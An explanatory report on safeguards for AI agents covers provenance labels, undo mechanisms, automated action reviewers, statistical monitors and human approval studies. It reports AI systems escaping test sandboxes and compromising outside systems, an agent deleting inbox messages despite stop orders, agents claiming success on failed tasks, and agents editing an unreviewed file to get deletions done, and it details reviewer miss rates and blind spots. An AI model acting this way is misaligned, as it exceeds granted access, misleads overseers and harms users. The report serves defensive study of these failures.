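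A later comparison makes it harder to say how much the labels contribute. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) ran CaMeL and a newer system called ELBA on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks. Both resisted all 105 attacks even with their policy checks turned off, so keeping untrusted text away from the planner was enough to defeat those attacks. The test provides no evidence about attacks on the data itself, like the changed address in the example.

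Much of the newer work tries to stop labels from spreading too far. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how, in the extreme, every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless. *Sightline* and *APPA* offer different remedies:

- *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually influenced a tool call and removes the labels of the others. Under a rule that blocked any call with side effects if it carried an untrusted label, none of 34 attack calls got through. With so few calls, a true failure rate of up to about 8% would still be consistent with that result.
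- *APPA* (2026) lets an agent carry on after it meets untrusted data. A separate branch of the agent reads the material and can return only an answer in a restricted form, so the main agent's own labels stay clean.

A designer can also allow exceptions, such as letting an agent follow one website's installation instructions or release one confidential figure. Someone then has to judge which exceptions are safe, which restores some of the reliance on judgment that labels were meant to remove.

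### Staging an action and undoing it

Chen and colleagues point out that two ways of acting can look equally capable yet differ greatly in how much damage a mistake can do and how easily someone can undo it. One shell command may do the work of many mouse clicks, so an error in it can affect more. But a click that confirms a deletion can be just as serious.

Several methods add a step between an agent's decision and its lasting effect. A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Git, for instance, can list the untracked files that a cleanup command would delete. The list helps only if a person or program checks it, and it can be out of date by the time the real command runs. Drafts work similarly for messages and documents. The agent writes an email, for example, but sending it is a separate step that the agent may not have permission to take.

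Delayed execution accepts a command but delays its effect. For example, a deleted file sits in a trash folder for a month, or a deletion request waits two days. This suits agents well because it doesn't interrupt them, but someone has to notice the mistake before the delay ends. The delay also has to cover every way to perform the action, which Railway's did not. If the agent has permission to empty the trash, the delay offers little protection.

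Version control protects only the files it tracks, and people often leave password files and large data sets out of it on purpose. Many documents have no version history. Anthropic offers a partial substitute in Cowork, where a folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable with deletion blocked. The last setting would presumably still let the agent overwrite a file's contents.

Backups are the last resort, for when the original is gone. A backup has to be out of the agent's reach, and someone has to have tested that it restores. It also has to be recent, because restoring it loses everything added after it was made.

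For some actions, none of this is enough:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | What helps beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a tracked file | Yes, from an earlier version | A history the agent cannot erase |
| Deleting a database | Only from a backup or during a delay | Backups under another account |
| Making a payment | Sometimes, if the bank or recipient cooperates | A spending limit or a delay |
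| Sending an email | No, though a correction can follow | A draft or a short sending delay |
| Leaking a password | The owner can cancel it but cannot reverse its use | Keeping it outside the sandbox |
| Leaking personal records | No | Limits on outgoing data |

Leaks are especially difficult because the owner may never learn of them. Anthropic warns that when hidden instructions cause an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorized request. For sent messages and leaked data, protection has to come before the agent acts.

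### The lost television edit

In October 2026, Tom's Hardware reported the deletion of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality competition. This is a case of failed recovery, although an agent may have had nothing to do with it. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) relayed the newspaper's report that hundreds of days of work had been lost, and called the AI claim disputed.

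TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, then investigated and attributed the deletion to human error, with no AI involved. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so editors could edit the season again, but the premiere moved from November 2026 to 2027.

Aftonbladet relied on its sources and TV4 on its own investigation, and the public accounts don't settle the matter. The incident is therefore a poor example of what agents do, but it still works as an example of repair, because the backup failed regardless of who deleted the edit. The footage was a second means of recovery and saved the season, though with months of delay. A trial restoration before the accident might have exposed the fault in the backup.

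### Agents that left their test environments

Limits on access can fail if they leave a gap and a capable agent finds it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in July in which the company's models got around controls designed to isolate them from the internet. The models then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person had directed them to do so. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reported in Fortune in September that agents had again escaped a sandbox and that the upgrades had proved insufficient.

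Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. A configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access, although they had been told they had none. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online in a test where the model had internet access by design.

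Anthropic admits that it relied mainly on one layer, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It now asks testers to verify the sandbox before every evaluation, state in the prompt what is off limits, and monitor runs as they happen. Its own monitor blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

These tests are a poor guide to how often commercial agents escape, because the models ran with reduced safeguards on tasks that rewarded finding ways around obstacles. But the incidents do show that a sandbox can fail if the model finds a flaw or someone leaves a gap, so it matters what the model could reach outside it and whether anyone is watching. Isolation can make watching harder, as when Cowork's virtual machine kept companies' own security software from monitoring activity inside it. Anthropic's remedy, event logs that administrators can retrieve later,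 does not replace live monitoring.

### Whether limits survive everyday use

A tight enough limit makes an agent safe but nearly useless. Anthropic makes this point about the temporary containers in which its chatbot runs code. They minimize the damage the agent can do, but they give it no lasting workspace or access to the user's files. People who need more will ask for more access or write broad rules that allow whole classes of action.

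Companies also loosen limits. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access was now routine. It argues that better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, and that not using agents now means giving up more. The company is safer only if the likelihood of failure falls faster than the damage from each failure grows. If failures become ten times rarer while the damage from each grows twentyfold, the expected loss doubles.

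Limiting what an agent can reach can also give it more freedom to work with fewer interruptions. Within Anthropic, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stay inside the sandbox no longer need approval.

Granting access per task answers part of the objection. An agent fixing a bug can get access to one repository and one branch for an hour, then different access for the next task. If someone grants too much access, it expires with the task instead of accumulating. Per-task access requires more components, and Anthropic found that its standard isolation tools held up while the components it had built itself failed.

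Someone also has to decide how much access each task needs. A person who sets permissions fifty times a day will probably start choosing the broadest option. CaMeL protects the plan from outsiders, but even it cannot determine how much access an unclear request such as "clean up old branches" requires.

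## Automated review of each action

An agent can stay within its access limits and still take an action the user didn't want. Developers increasingly use a second AI model to check each action for this. Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for customers on one business plan. In August 2026 the company made it the default for new sessions on most plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default on every plan from version 2.1.283.

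### How auto mode handles a tool call

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to update a web page by following a guide published online. Under the design that Anthropic describes, the agent's actions would go through these steps:

1. The agent reads and searches the project's files. Tools that cannot change anything are on a fixed allow-list, so the harness runs them without review.
2. The agent edits the page. Edits inside the project folder also run without review. This keeps routine work fast, and Anthropic reasons that programmers can inspect such edits through version control.
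3. The agent asks to download the guide. Web requests, shell commands, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer all go to the automated reviewer. Its first stage is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the request, a second stage reads the same material, reasons about it and makes the final decision.
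5. If the request goes ahead, another check scans the downloaded text for hidden instructions before the agent reads it. When it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning that tells the agent to stick to what the user asked for. It also scans other tool results, including the contents of files.
6. If the reviewer blocks the request, the harness gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way and not to work around the block.
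7. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness hands control back to a person. If no person is connected, it ends the process.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness still applies fixed rules that forbid an action or require asking the user, and it checks them before the reviewer gets involved. Auto mode suspends a user's broadest "always allow" rules, such as one that permits any Python script, because they would exempt the most powerful commands from review.

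The reviewer has more than twenty default rules about what to block, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, and skipping checks on shared systems. A few exceptions apply, such as installing software that the project already lists. The reviewer then checks what the user authorized. Anything the agent decided on its own counts as unauthorized, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction.

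Agents sometimes delegate part of a task to a helper agent, which receives its instructions as if a user had written them. A reviewer watching only the helper would therefore assume that the user had authorized the whole assignment. Auto mode reviews the assignment when the main agent delegates it, and reviews the helper's actions again before the results are returned.

### What the reviewer reads

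The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations because an agent could argue the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had already approved something. It also removes tool results, mainly to defend against prompt injection.

Anthropic also tested showing the reviewer other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because a shorter record is easier to read. The reviewer missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but without the user's messages it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

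If an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, auto mode's reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up, because the reviewer doesn't see tool results. Labels that record where data came from, like those in CaMeL, could show which, but the reviewer doesn't use them.

### Error rates and consent

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a check blocks, and the false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

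| Actions tested | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn the filter's blocks, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. It removed about 95% of the filter's false alarms but also allowed about 11% of the overeager actions the filter had caught.

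The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to everyday use because it was measured on actions from real sessions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. It is also imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases. If they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the reviewer treated that as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

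Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission prompts. It is arguably a step backward for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and the company doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

### Vague requests and unreviewed edits

Consent is harder to judge when the request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files or remove code branches. Many of the requests left exact targets unclear, and permitted targets sat next to similar forbidden ones. A language model labeled each action as safe or unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

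The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions (81.0%), partly because the reviewer did not check file edits inside the project. Those edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were unsafe. Among the actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

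The unreviewed edits mattered most when the task was to delete stored files. The test environment kept its list of stored files in the project folder, and the agent often edited that list when it couldn't find the usual delete command. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was not trying to avoid review and only used a tool it had available. Anthropic exempts edits because version control makes them easy to inspect, but that reason is weaker for a file that controls a live system. Since fixed rules come before the reviewer, a company could presumably add one that requires a person to approve edits to such files.

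Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rates directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they built their test around unclear permissions, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. The results still show that a reviewer's miss rate depends on the kind of work.

A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why the rates were so high. It gave the same 128 tasks to Claude Code, Codex and a third product, Qwen Code, whose reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed. But in 132 of those 143 actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one request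 asked for the deletion of old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own. A careful person might have approved the same action, so these miss rates reflect missing instructions as much as bad judgment.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the system the agent could touch. On the same 132 recorded actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, but users' own instructions often won't be.

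Codex's reviewer rates both how well the request authorizes an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the added sentences, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorized but only medium risk. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. The reviewer had identified the limit on what was authorized but treated it as one factor among several.

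### Effects that a command does not reveal

Even a reviewer that knows what the user allowed may not know what a command will do. Programmers often use a short command to clear out temporary files and rebuild a project. A reviewer that reads only the command cannot tell what it will delete, because that depends on a script in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another.

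The CAPER system first runs the command in an isolated container with no network access. It records which files the command changed, which sensitive files it read and which connections it tried to make, then gives the reviewer a short report. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. If not, CAPER restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's reviewer with CAPER and kept the rest of Claude Code the same. Harmful outcomes fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on a general set of 682 tasks, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on 102 tasks in which the harm lay inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. The second set suits CAPER, which was designed around hidden effects. The agent and the reviewer ran on models from companies other than Anthropic, so the experiment compares the two designs but does not measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

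The reduction in false alarms may be more useful. In the researchers' own harness, a reviewer without the report blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks that looked identical to dangerous ones, while a reviewer with the report blocked 1.0%. Asking the model to predict a command's effects reduced harm about as well as observing them, but it left false alarms at 61.8%. CAPER cannot help with an action whose effects leave the container, such as sending an email, because the trial run would already do the harm.

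A reviewer that judges single actions well may also do little to make whole tasks safer. In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's *OSGuard* (2026), a test of agents that operate desktop programs, the best reviewer classified 79.9% of individual actions correctly. When it supervised an agent through 45 complete tasks, the number that the agent finished unsafely fell only from 17 (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%).

### Tests with deliberate attacks

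All of these tests involved ordinary requests. Two outside tests used deliberate attacks, and Anthropic gave their results in its August announcement, where it also reported that auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer, mostly by giving it more information about the code repository it was protecting. The reviewer's miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic had seen some of those attacks, a separate set it never saw provides better evidence. On that set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

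Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks it had tuned against an older Claude model. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Repeating a scenario adds less information than trying a new one, so the test can't rule out that attacks would succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

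The result is also weak evidence of how well the reviewer works, because nearly every attack on the same models failed even without auto mode. The average success rate without it was 0.09%, or about two attempts in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720, so the reviewer and the scan had almost nothing left to stop. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are more informative about automated review, because attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts without it and 5.83% with it. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the web browser for both companies' products, so the test left out protections built into their browser tools. OpenAI had also updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

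Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the researcher Johann Rehberger later reported an attack that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode. Anthropic replied that auto mode is a best-effort measure that does not guarantee security, and that users who need that guarantee should rely on isolation and control of outgoing network traffic.

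### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex starts from the sandbox. Anything the sandbox already permits runs without review, and the reviewer judges only requests to go beyond it, such as contacting a blocked website or changing a file outside the permitted folders. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

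- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and 720 went to the reviewer.
- The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7.
- After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped to ask the user.

Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The low number of refusals doesn't show that the reviewer judged well, because an unknown number of the 713 approvals may have been mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues therefore tested the reviewer on artificial cases, where it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the researchers included further categories, such as destructive deletions, though they considered many of the extra misses too minor to block.

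Codex's reviewer is an agent and gets more information than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it sees tool results and the messages the agent it reviews shows the user, but not that agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. This helps it identify what a command would affect, but exposes it to outside text and to the agent's account of its own work.

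A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

### CURA, a statistical alarm

A monitor can also track how a run is going without judging whether individual actions are allowed. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (*CURA*, 2026) built one for agents that operate a desktop computer. They wanted an outside signal because the agent's own reports were unreliable. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks, and in 64 of those failures it claimed success at the end.

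CURA makes no calls to a language model of its own. At each step it combines six signals into a score, *S*. They include how much text the agent produces, how often it writes phrases such as "not working", and whether the screen changes in unexpected ways. It then updates a running total:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + S_t − 0.5)

Here *t* is the step number. Ordinary steps pull the total toward zero, while a long stretch of unusual ones pushes it up. The alarm sounds when the total crosses a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using only successful runs, which guarantees with 95% confidence that the alarm sounds in at most 10% of successful runs, as long as future runs resemble the ones used to set it.

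At that setting, CURA flagged 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs. A simpler alarm based only on the amount of text caught 34% at a similar false-alarm rate, compared with 41% for CURA on runs not used to calibrate it.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures, and CURA caught none of the failures in media-player or document tasks. Those runs usually ended quickly, and the agent showed no sign of trouble before wrongly reporting success. An agent that confidently deletes the wrong database in one step would probably show no sign of trouble either. CURA is therefore better at detecting a stuck agent than at stopping a single dangerous action. Kumar and colleagues did not test agents that were trying to avoid detection.

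### When most blocks are false alarms

CURA flagged about 30 of the 71 failed runs and 19 of the 290 successful ones, so about 61% of its alarms were correct. That share could be so high because about a fifth of the runs failed. Dangerous actions are probably much rarer than failed tasks, so with the same error rates, a larger share of blocks would be false alarms.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a reviewer has auto mode's March error rates, with 17% of dangerous actions missed and 0.4% of harmless ones blocked. In a million actions:

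1. 100 are dangerous. The reviewer blocks 83 and misses 17.
2. 999,900 are harmless. The reviewer blocks 0.4% of them, or about 4,000.
3. Of about 4,083 blocks in total, 83 are real dangers, which is about 2%.

A person asked to check every blocked action would see about 48 false alarms for each real danger. After a few dozen false alarms, they would have good reason to expect the next block to be a mistake too, and might approve the one dangerous action. The automated reviewer's errors would then combine with the person's.

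The frequency of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The following figures vary one assumption at a time:

| Dangerous actions | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Blocks that are real dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 0.04% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 0.4% | 17% |

With auto mode's first stage alone, only about one blocked action in 900 would be dangerous. Catching every dangerous action would barely change what the person sees, while cutting false alarms tenfold would help a great deal. This is a good reason to add the second stage, even though it lets more dangerous actions through.

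It also explains why auto mode sends most blocks back to the agent. After a false alarm, the agent can then retry without a person having to step in. Three blocks in a row are a stronger sign of trouble than one, although a single misunderstanding can cause all three if the agent keeps trying similar actions. The limit of twenty blocks per session is less selective, because at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session would reach it after about 5,000 harmless actions. Codex stops the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews, so scattered false alarms over a long session don't add up in the same way.

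The number of blocks is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is working. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a block, and treats this as a sign that the reviewer is effective. But at a 0.4% false-positive rate, about 10% of sessions with only 26 harmless actions would contain at least one false alarm. Someone would have to check a sample of the blocks to see how many were correct, and a sample of the approvals to see what the reviewer missed.

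### Whether the reviewer shares the agent's weaknesses

A model that reviews an agent's actions may miss the same problems as the agent. At launch, auto mode's reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models users could choose as the agent. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model as both agent and reviewer. Choosing another developer's model does not remove the risk of a common-cause failure, as the earlier tests of paired reviewers showed.

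Restricting what the reviewer sees solves part of the problem, even if the same model does both jobs, because the reviewer doesn't read the agent's justifications or the outside text that may have misled the agent. Anthropic found that its reviewer did better without the agent's messages, which supports this restriction. The reviewer also has a narrower task. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to finish its work may treat an approval requirement as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

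Two models can make the same mistake because they lack the same fact. If the user never said whose files the agent could delete, using a separate model for review doesn't supply that information. A more capable reviewer may not help either. When Yang and colleagues replaced the reviewers in Codex and Qwen Code with stronger models, misses rose slightly, from 77 to 82 of 84 in Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 in Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the harness counts a refusal as a block. The stronger model also blocked far more harmless actions.

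Restricting what reviewers see can make them miss forbidden actions even when it is clear what the user has permitted. Yang and colleagues tested nine models using the same procedure, with the limits stated in the request. Without tool results, the models missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations because the command gave the job's number but not its owner. With tool results, they missed 4%. The test included no hidden instructions in the material the reviewers read, so it doesn't show how much protection they would lose by reading it.

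A compromise is to give the reviewer selected facts without the agent's explanation of them. When a command could discard unsaved work, auto mode now gives the reviewer the state of the code repository before the command runs. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. CAPER takes the same approach when it reports a command's effects.

A misaligned model may hide its intentions. A reviewer can still block its harmful actions, but Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review should not count as protection against a scheming model, which might make a harmful request look harmless. Anthropic and OpenAI both suggest also monitoring the model's reasoning, which may reveal an intention that no single action does.

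## Approving an action before it happens

Many agent products stop before a risky action and ask the user to approve it. This can be a strong safeguard because the user knows what they wanted, which an automated reviewer can only infer. But its value depends on how carefully users read each request, and measurements from 2026 suggest that many barely read them.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop if an action waits until they approve it, and on the loop if it goes ahead unless they stop it. The difference shows when the person does nothing. If they go to lunch without responding and the action is still waiting when they come back, they were in the loop.

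*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that on several major agent platforms, the agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after "an explicit, recorded decision". One example is Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can either ask for a simple confirmation or hand control to a person who changes the details before anything runs.

The buttons on the screen don't always show which arrangement is in force:

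- **A prompt that approves itself after a minute.** The person is on the loop, even though the prompt has "approve" and "deny" buttons, because silence lets the action run. If the prompt refused the action after a minute, they would be in the loop.
- **An email that waits 30 seconds before sending.** The person is on the loop, and the delay protects only someone who is watching. A draft that the agent has no power to send would put them in the loop.
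- **A plan that a person approves, followed by steps that they don't.** The person is in the loop for the plan. For the steps they are on the loop if they are watching and able to intervene, and otherwise they have no role until the work is finished. Approving "remove the unused storage volumes" still leaves the agent to decide which volumes are unused.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests a countdown for reversible actions, so that the user has time to cancel before the agent proceeds by default. A countdown can be a sensible choice, but it is a mistake to count it as approval.

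The harness also has to make the agent wait for approval. An instruction to wait doesn't ensure that a person approves the action, because the agent may not follow it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and ignored instructions to stop.

Being in the loop says nothing about attention, however. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading is still in the loop.

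### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default, it published an experiment that measured how often people stop a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

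The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. About five in six dangerous commands got through even early on, so fatigue within the session explains only part of the failure.

Anthropic also reported how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

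| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the person and auto mode, together they would have stopped 943 (937 + 6), or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Part of the reason is that people and auto mode tended to miss the same commands. If their misses had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the same 13.6% rate as for everything else. They caught 6, so these commands seem to have been harder for people too.

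But even if the pair's misses had been fully independent, the two together would have stopped only about 953 commands, or 90.5%. The overlap accounts for roughly ten missed commands, and the testers' low catch rate accounts for far more. If the testers had caught 60% of the commands auto mode missed, the pair would have stopped about 1,007, or 95.6%.

### Limits of the experiment

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk. Older research on browser warnings shows how much that can matter. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews a laboratory study in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had led them to click through a security warning, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. In another study it reviews, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those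 using their own passwords did. People guarding their own systems would probably do better than 13.6%, but the experiment with the testers can't establish how much better.

The testers' level of expertise is also unclear. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, but the caption of a chart that Willison reproduces calls them "paid developers".

The drop from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue. Unless the timing of the dangerous prompt was random, testers who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

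Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, either. If auto mode repeatedly missed the same few, the overlap calculation describes only those. The published results also omit how many harmless commands each side refused during the study, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's 0.4% false-positive rate in March makes excessive blocking an unlikely explanation for its lead, but it would be useful to see both error rates from the same test.

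Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supports a setting that lets customers run its agents for longer. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which helps, but Anthropic designed the comparison and chose what to publish. Most of these problems are too small to reverse a gap of 75 percentage points. They matter more for the claim that people catch only one dangerous command in seven, which may not hold outside the study.

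### Better results in a shorter test

Approval performed much better in Yan's experiment, also from August 2026. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overeager, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

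The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overeager actions and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones. Most of them approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of the overeager actions.

Several differences could explain why these people did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They saw 18 prompts instead of dozens, and plain descriptions instead of commands. More than a third of the prompts should have been refused, and being asked about their preferences beforehand may have made them more alert. The experiment can't separate these effects.

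The actions also differed. Nobody wants a clearly dangerous command to run, but a traveler may be glad to have $12 travel insurance they didn't ask for. Approving an unrequested action like this also authorizes it, so some of what Yan counts as failures may be decisions the user would stand by.

Another group of 44 had an automated reviewer that ran some actions itself and referred the rest to the person. The reviewer referred all seven overeager actions, but people approved them 46% of the time. Referring an overeager action to a person therefore may not stop it.

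Yan's third group set standing rules in advance. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, participants could choose to allow it, forbid it or be asked about it. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved about two-thirds of the overeager actions they were asked about. The share of overeager actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve every action. Yan added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was similar among the original participants.

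The third group's rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But "ask" only postpones a decision, and 133 of the 148 overeager actions that went ahead in this group did so because the participant approved them when asked. Rules allowed the other 15. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling is a poor measure of protection.

### Approval in everyday use

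Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures, up from the 93% it reported in March. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex. But the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish that, because a perfectly careful person would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. The experiment is better evidence because it put a known danger in front of each person.

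Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. Plans arrive less often than single actions and are written in terms of the user's own goal. But users often reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch.

Many users no longer see some prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Its wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks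 or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with checks turned off.

A user who writes such a rule approves thousands of later actions at once and doesn't review any of them individually. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31, the approval prompt didn't tell the user enough, for instance because it showed a short command that ran a hidden script, and a few reports involved both problems. Because the sample includes only cases where damage occurred, it doesn't show how often either problem leads to damage.

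Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

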